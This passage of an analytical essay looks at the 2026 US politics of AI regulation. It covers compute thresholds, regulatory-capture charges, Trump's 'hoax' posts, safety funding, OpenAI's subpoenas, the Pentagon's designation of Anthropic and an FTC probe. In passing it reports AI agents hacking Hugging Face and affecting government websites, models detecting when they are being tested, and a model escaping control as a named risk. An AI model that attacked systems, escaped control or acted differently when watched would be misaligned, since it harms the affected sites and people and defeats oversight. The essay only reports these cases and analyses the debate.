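| SB 53, California (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
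| EU AI Act (2024) | Extra duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Models above 10²⁵ operations, by Sacks's account |

The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations is large. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. One chip would take about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵, which costs $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ costs $140 million, and 10²⁷ costs $1.4 billion. These sums leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they show that a well-funded start-up could cross the 10²⁵ line. More start-ups will cross it every year as computing gets cheaper.

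Sacks's objection to the number is therefore sound. He first raised it in October, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he raised it again on 30 November, pointing out that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cut-off. In the October post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On that view, Congress could remove much of the problem by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test like the one in SB 53. With that test, the $2 million in the example would never exceed 0.4 percent of a company's revenue.

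The drawback of a higher threshold is that it exempts more of the smaller models, which Newsom warned in his veto could also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those people can download and alter.

Safety rules are most likely to favour some companies over others when they apply to such open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, block dangerous users and switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) it has published. A rule requiring companies to monitor every user would cost Anthropic some money and make open release impossible. It would also hurt start-ups, because many build products on free models that they could never afford to train.

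Wiener met part of this objection by amending SB 1047 so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Other duties are harder to adjust. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which is a good reason to treat it more strictly beforehand if the danger is real. Such a rule would favour companies that keep their weights private, even if an impartial official had written it.

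### What Anthropic would gain

Regulation adds little to the obstacles already facing companies that try to compete with frontier labs. A newcomer that must raise $1.4 billion for a single training run will not give up over a few million dollars in audits. The charge that frontier labs use regulation to shield themselves from competition is therefore unconvincing for their closest rivals, though it could apply to companies a level or two below.

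A joint slowdown could be worth more to the labs. Each lab spends heavily on new models partly because the others do, and if all of them slowed down, each could save money and sell its existing models for longer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason companies might agree to it, but a critic can read it as describing a cartel.

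The waiting period is less obviously good for Anthropic. If every company has to wait 90 days between model generations, the leader stays ahead. But companies still catching up could copy known methods during that time, and a rule that applied only to the most capable models would slow the leader more than its competitors. Karpf says Anthropic is currently the leader, yet he argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company because it already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of others.

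Another kind of evidence came from a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The labs could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

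Anthropic's AI bill made safety advocates furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought Anthropic's bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that the company was putting its business interests ahead of its fears.

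Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft turned existing proposals into legal language for a few offices and left out newer ideas such as pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, people assume it is asking for what the bill contains. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the text.

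Sacks thought the leaked draft would regulate too many companies, and Hashim thought it would barely restrain Anthropic. Both could be right. A law that covered even small companies but almost never stopped a release would be close to what Stigler predicted, because small companies would have to pay for evaluators while the largest faced little risk of a ban. The draft is the best evidence so far for the capture charge. The November essay is evidence against the charge, because in it Amodei asked for government power to block training as well as releases, and for a waiting period that Anthropic would have to observe.

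Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who has long written about alliances between big business and big government, thinks "capture" is the wrong word. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney 2026), he says big business has no need to capture these regulations because it fathered them. He calls the result "regulatory robbery". His account is close to Stigler's original theory, and its advantage over Sacks's version is that it requires no conspiracy or false alarm, since large companies could gain from a rule they sincerely believed in.

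Companies could even gain from a rule they hadn't asked for, as the privacy study suggests, so their gain would be poor evidence of why the rule exists. It would still be a good reason to have other people write the details. Noah (2026) reached a similar position from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that Trump is wrong to reject regulation but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

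### Whether the gain explains the warning

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that people with nothing to gain from favourable rules are just as worried about AI as company heads are. If company heads had made up the danger to win such rules, these people should be less worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority.

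Alexander also points to people who gave up jobs or money to speak out. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

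Amodei and Altman also discussed the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the charge that they invented it. In a long recorded debate with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make the competing organizations cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs working with an international body modelled on NATO. The plan of September 2026 is recognizably the same idea, and Amodei had no company to protect in 2017. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

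Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the fear began as a business strategy, because a belief can't come from an interest that the person acquired later. But business interests could still affect what the company heads do about the fear. Someone can sincerely dread superintelligence and still repeatedly conclude that the right response is the one that keeps his company growing.

Karpf takes roughly this view. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In contrast, VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the longest stage of building a model. These delays probably hurt the company somewhat, though six weeks is short and Anthropic chose the length itself.

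So the evidence best fits a mixed motive. The company's warnings seem sincere, and it has long wanted some regulation, but the leaked draft suggests that commercial interests influence which rules it will ask for.

### Discounting a warning

Even a proven motive would not show that the danger is small. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Someone who sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but that does not make fires less dangerous.

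People often have to take a speaker's word for something, however, and then they have good reason to discount testimony from someone with an interest in the matter. If Amodei says that AI has drastically sped up research inside Anthropic, most readers can't check, so his shareholding matters a lot. It is irrelevant if he argues that a swarm of more capable agents could have done far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face, because readers can examine the incident and judge the reasoning for themselves.

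Probability theory gives the size of the discount. What counts is how much likelier a person would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener at first thinks there is a 10 percent chance of serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert with nothing to gain would give a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. That warning is 4 times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's odds should rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A company head who profits from alarm might give the warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent if it weren't. That warning is only 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds should rise only to 1 to 8,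 or about 11 percent.

A speaker's motive can therefore make a warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. The estimate would fall below 10 percent only if the speaker were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger than when there was.

People who say the danger is small can have a financial interest too. Huang sells chips, Andreessen and Sacks invest in AI companies, and all three would have reason to play the danger down if it were real. A listener who ignores everyone with money at stake has to ignore them along with Amodei and Altman. That leaves mostly academics, former employees and nonprofit researchers. Some of them have interests too, as Andreessen said, but a university pays a computer scientist the same salary whether he expects catastrophe or not. Going by the survey Alexander cites, a listener who trusted only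 such people would end up fairly worried.

Sacks's charge does the most damage when people extend it from Anthropic to everyone who shares the company's fears. Bengio, for example, has no frontier model to protect from competition, and he backed SB 1047 while the largest AI companies opposed it.

The remedy for facts that only the companies know is to let outsiders check them, which is the purpose of embedded evaluators. Karpf's criticism of this idea is the most useful part of the capture argument. He writes that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a lab for their access and perhaps their pay would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also expects many of them to eventually apply for jobs at the labs, which pay far more. Congress could address some of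 these problems by charging the labs a fee and having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the labs pay them directly.

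## The charges of hoax, coordination and hidden funding

People can accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture without denying that AI is dangerous, because a company can profit from a true warning. In September 2026 critics of the AI safety movement went further. Trump called the danger a hoax, implying that somebody made it up. David Sacks and others alleged that somebody had organized the public alarm, and some critics traced it to a few rich donors. These charges need different evidence, because a fear can be mistaken without having been invented, and an organized publicity campaign can still be right.

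### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

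Two current Anthropic employees also agreed in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Employees who admit this about their own company are unlikely to be helping it sell anything.

Coxon said in his post that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That is good evidence of sincerity, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. The headline on Mills's article calls him a whistleblower,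 though he alleged no misconduct.

### Trump's posts and the call to Huang

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September. The next day, on a trip to Ireland, Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

On Monday Trump wrote six posts about AI on Truth Social. In one he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and said he was breaking another hoax, the claim that AI would destroy the world and robots would march into American cities. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) has the fullest account of the posts. Trump called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him describing a "SICK conspiracy" against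 AI and data centres that pleased only China, and saying that the one guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang during a live on-stage interview in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Huang put the call on speaker. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump told an audience of thousands of executives, investors and founders that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax and that "the robots will not be taking over". Stan (2026) reports in *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president. By 16 September, Hallas reported, Sacks was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated".

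In one of his arguments, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Industries do ask for regulation, as Stigler's theory predicts. The tobacco company Philip Morris, for example, supported the 2009 law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration, while some of its rivals complained that the law would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Trump's claim that the rules would ruin Anthropic also contradicts Sacks's claim that they would make it richer. If Trump is right, the capture charge fails, and a chief executive who asks for such rules is probably sincere.

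Trump's point about China has some merit, because China could gain if only the United States slowed down. But that doesn't show that China, or anyone working for it, started the alarm. China's own minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned the day before that AI endangered his country's security. Trump also wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would put no obstacles in AI's way, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had said it.

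The administration had earlier taken some AI risks seriously. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for it to consider reviewing frontier models before release, as Basu (2026) recounts in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Trump weakened the plan, which would have allowed 90 days for a review, after Sacks and industry leaders objected to the delay. In one of his September posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He could consistently reply that he had called only the takeover story a hoax and that he took hacking seriously, but much of what makes the takeover story persuasive now is a hacking incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

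"Hoax" is the hardest of the charges to defend, because a hoaxer has to know the story is false. Amodei and Altman were describing the danger before they had AI companies to promote, though they may be badly wrong about how likely it is, as Huang thinks they are.

### "Doomer Industrial Complex" and "psyop"

Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" adapts "military-industrial complex", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 term for the armed forces and the arms makers who shared an interest in more weapons. It implies that people whose salaries depend on AI risk need the risk to look large. People in any field funded by grants face that pressure, and it would lead them to exaggerate a danger more often than to invent one.

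Sacks includes former officials of the Biden administration in the complex. Some of them joined Anthropic in 2025, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at the National Security Council. Officials often move to companies in the field they oversaw, which is a fair reason to watch the rules they write. Sacks also moved between investing in AI and advising the president on it.

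Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extends the charge to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works with METR; and some researchers who used to study disinformation. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, argues that the same kind of people are using talk of safety to gain power over a new technology. Its concern about power is reasonable, because evaluators embedded in AI companies would have a good deal of it, and the public should know who they are. But much of its evidence is guilt by association. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests models well. It also objects that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, but this is weak evidence of a partisan plot, because RAND has long worked for the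 US military under presidents of both parties.

On the *All-In* episode that followed Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation), a military term for a planned effort to change what an audience believes or does. They connected it to the coming midterm elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI, Basu reports. Presumably, the theory is that frightened voters would accept rules against the free models that compete with the big labs.

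Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" and wants to build it, made the more careful case for coordination. In Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he argues that Coxon belonged to an organized network of effective altruists before he joined either lab, and that the network helped him time and spread his message. He says the press was wrong to describe Coxon as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became afraid. But Goertzel does not allege a hoax, and he writes that Coxon's "doomerism seems heartfelt".

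If he is right about Coxon's past, the resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the labs. Someone who becomes frightened while working at a lab has probably seen something there, but someone who was already frightened on arrival may only have confirmed what he expected. The correction doesn't affect Hubinger's reply or Coxon's remark that models often detect when people are testing them, which other researchers can check.

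In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, explains how the post could spread without anyone organizing it. People had resigned over safety before, but their warnings had mostly faded without spreading beyond their own community. Lambert argues that the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI system's breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow then made a wider audience receptive. In his account, Coxon had no idea what his post would set off.

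Goertzel and Lambert could each be partly right. Friends with media experience can help a post spread in its first few hours, but they can't make 100 million people care about it. The effective altruist network existed throughout the years when such warnings got little attention, so it doesn't explain why this one spread, and the events of the summer explain that better.

Sacks's word "orchestrated" could mean that people helped Coxon with publicity, which is normal for anyone with a cause and which Sacks's allies do for theirs. It could also mean that somebody arranged the resignation itself, but that claim would need much stronger evidence, such as messages or payments. The lost shares don't settle whether the resignation was timed to the election. Another two months would have taken Coxon to about election day, so a suspicious reader could say that he gave up the shares to speak before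 the vote.

### Who pays for AI safety work

The charge about money has the firmest basis. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder of work on AI risk for most of the past decade. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the end of 2023 it had given more than $300 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Much of this paid for technical research, some of it at universities, but Open Philanthropy also built up a presence in Washington.

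In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy later became the main backer of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical training in government for a year or two. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that this money was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December he reported that RAND had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

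The funder also has close ties to the labs. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its grant notice that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and another large donor to AI safety groups, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Sacks's best evidence is that people who were paying for warnings about AI also had a stake in a company that issues such warnings and could benefit from AI rules.

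They were never the only donors, however. The Future of Life Institute got its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The recipients also disagree with one another, which counts against the charge that someone is directing all of them. The institute wants to ban what Anthropic is trying to build, while other groups in the same circle work with the company on testing.

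Open Philanthropy has said that it funds this work because it considers the danger serious and thinks too few others pay for it. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and lets host offices direct its fellows' work. Both statements may be accurate without fully answering the objection. A donor who never instructs a fellow has still decided that Congress should have more staff who know about AI, and so a smaller share who know about something else. A fellowship that recruits through AI safety groups will also tend to attract people who share those groups' worries.

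Open Philanthropy published its grants in a searchable public database, so "hidden" is mostly the wrong word for its funding. But few voters search grant databases, and a senator advised by a fellow may not know who pays the fellow's salary. Advocates could easily address this complaint by naming their main funders whenever they testify or publish. Even Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of AI companies, concedes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) that well-funded groups are trying hard to publicise their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

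### What shared funding can prove

A donor can pay people to say something they don't believe, or pay people who already believe it to say it more often. The money is the reason for the opinion only in the first case. The order of events helps to tell the two cases apart. Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, two years before he opened LawZero, a nonprofit research group. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute gave LawZero money to start because he was already worried.

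Shared funding does affect how much weight a listener should give to agreement among experts. Suppose a listener starts with a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent expert who warns of it doubles those odds. Five such experts would raise the odds to 32 to 9, or about 78 percent. But suppose one donor chose all five because they were already worried. They would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement is not evidence of danger, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent. The real situation is somewhere between these two cases, since donors also look for competence, and competent people sometimes change their minds. A long list of worried organizations is therefore weaker evidence than it appears if the same few people pay for most of them.

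As with Amodei's warnings, the discount applies only to claims that listeners have to take on trust, not to experiments that other researchers can repeat. The 2023 survey of AI researchers falls between the two. AI Impacts, which ran it, has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, and a pollster can shift answers by how it words the questions. But the questions are public, and the respondents came from across the field and were not chosen by the funder for their views.

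Money can also bring a true claim more attention than it deserves. If donors had spent as much on the danger of AI-enabled fraud, Congress would probably have heard more about fraud. Critics on the left were making this complaint about priorities long before Sacks did. It is legitimate, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

### Money on the other side

Critics who point to the money behind AI safety groups have wealthy backers on their own side too. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a network of political committees that supports faster AI development, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed a separate operation of more than $100 million. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups have themselves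 been promoting the "psyop" story, along with long threads exposing people who warn about AI and tabloid articles that look planted.

None of this refutes the argument that delaying AI will cause deaths, and Open Philanthropy's grants don't refute the argument for restraint either. Donations are also a poor guide to what donors believe. Brockman funds the campaign for speed, yet he thinks that a sufficiently advanced AI might be beyond human control.

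Both sides are well funded. By Gage's count, committees that favour safety or oppose the AI industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million in the 2026 elections, while the technology investors' side spent $27.9 million. The donors differ in how much they stand to gain. Andreessen invests in AI and would profit directly from the policy his money supports, so his motives deserve more suspicion than those of Moskovitz and Tallinn. Those two also invested in Anthropic, however, and their motives would deserve less suspicion if they had not.

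### A hoax among other hoaxes

In his posts, Trump compared AI risk to the investigation of his campaign's links to Russia, his two impeachments and what he called the "Global Warming Scam". Basu adds that Trump has used the word "hoax" for the Epstein files and for complaints about the cost of living. His supporters already know what they think of these subjects and of the people who raise them, so they can put AI risk in the same category without knowing anything about AI.

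Climate change shows how far a charge of hoax can spread. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. In 2003 Senator James Inhofe, also a Republican, suggested that man-made global warming might be the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people, and by the time Trump ran for president, many Republican politicians thought it risky to say they accepted the science. Meanwhile, oil companies had funded groups that cast doubt on it. The funding was a good reason to check those groups' claims, but the evidence that the claims were wrong came from decades of temperature measurements. No such measurements exist yet for superintelligence, so a voter who hears that AI risk is a hoax has less evidence to check that claim against.

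Basu reports that people inside the AI labs also fear that the public will come to regard warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics. That would hurt them even if most voters agreed with the warnings, because a Republican legislator who wanted a testing law would have to contradict the president to explain why.

Some Republicans did not go along, among them Steve Bannon and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Senator Josh Hawley had joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 on a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. Republican resistance to the industry's wishes was broader in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Many of those senators were thinking of children's safety or states' rights, and their votes do not show that they believed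 AI could cause extinction. But the vote does show that AI had not yet divided the parties as climate change has.

Trump's own statements soon became harder to classify. In September he had written "guardrails" in scornful quotation marks, but on 29 September, two weeks after the "Hoax Buster" posts, his White House hosted the labs' voluntary safety accord. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details. He could support guardrails against hacking or military accidents without believing in a robot takeover. Still, he had earlier called himself the only guardrail AI needed, and by early December he was asking China to help him build more.

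## What the labels have cost the people labelled

A label stigmatises people only if it brings penalties. Since 2025, people who want AI slowed or regulated have faced subpoenas, investigations, a lawsuit and the loss of government business, but it is hard to tie any of these to a label. An official might go after Anthropic because he thinks its chief executive is a doomer, because of a contract dispute, or because voters dislike AI companies. If someone who did the same thing without fearing a catastrophe would have fared just as badly, the label probably mattered little.

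### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In the summer of 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, the youth group that had supported AI licensing in 2023 and now had about three staff. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin made this public on 10 October and accused the company of trying to intimidate its critics while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, the California transparency law.

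Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoena was part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. Kwon said that anyone who gets involved in a lawsuit should expect such requests, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring and whether they were working together.

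Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to wonder whether he was funding other critics. That explains some of what OpenAI asked for, but not why it needed Encode's messages about SB 53, a bill unrelated to Musk's case. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group. Johnston said the company had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Encode and The Midas Project both denied taking Musk's money.

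NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. They included the San Francisco Foundation, which gives grants to local charities, and Ekō, which campaigns against many kinds of corporate abuse. Neither is known for worrying about extinction. All seven had criticized OpenAI's restructuring or its conduct, so "doomer" is a poor explanation for why they were subpoenaed. OpenAI seems to have treated them as opponents in a business dispute worth many billions of dollars.

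The subpoenas still did some damage. A group of three has to stop its other work to answer a legal demand, and OpenAI, then worth about $500 billion, could pay lawyers to write them all year. Johnston said insurers later refused to cover his organization because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that he was saying so at possible risk to his career. Calvin and Johnston kept criticizing the company, and Newsom had signed SB 53 before Calvin told his story.

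### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic suffered the largest penalty. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

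Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

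Each side had a serious argument. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved, and that AI would make surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had not foreseen. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out, and a commander does have a real problem if he can't tell in advance whether his software will work. The opinion gave the Pentagon some support. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way.

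It is unclear whether that problem justified the response, since the Pentagon could have just ended the contract and bought from someone else. It went further and barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 27 February Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Trump called the company "woke". Hegseth used one of the movement's labels when he announced the punishment, accusing Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'".

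Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, calling it illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government, and in August the court found that designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. On free speech, Stanciuc reports, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation.

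On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

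Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman, like Amodei, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so fear of superintelligence didn't disqualify a supplier. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it had accepted the "lawful use" language that Anthropic rejected. OpenAI's deal therefore supports the majority's view that the quarrel was about a contract. The dispute also concerned how the military may use an existing model, not whether anyone should build a more powerful one.

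The label explains the severity of the penalty better than its cause, though the Pentagon may have been severe simply to frighten other suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk. On that reading, a radio maker could receive the same penalty for refusing a contract clause.

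### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI labs over the dangers their products might pose to consumers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. A senior official said the agency would demand documents and testimony from developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

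An obvious innocent explanation is that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. The official said that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had been concerned about the companies before then, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation had begun earlier in the year. People who want restraint have asked for years for an official with legal powers to look into such incidents, so it would be odd for them to see it as persecution when one did.

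The treatment of Anthropic is more suspicious, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency said individuals at other companies had received similar demands but would not name them. Anthropic had warned in its offering filing that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the agency's focus appears to bear this out.

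But Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models affected government websites, and Amodei did not mention them when he met Trump in late September. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post on the evening of Friday 9 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Any company that waited to disclose such an incident could expect investigators to take an interest, whatever its chief executive believed about the risk of extinction from AI.

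Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, METR sells nothing to consumers, and its job is to find the dangers the FTC says it is worried about. The FTC may want METR mainly as a witness. Ferguson has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they have instructed in a cybersecurity test end up hacking someone, a rule that could also cover outside testers. The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic ran to 50 pages each. If METR gets one as long, it will have to answer with a small fraction of either company's staff.

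### The subscribers' antitrust suit

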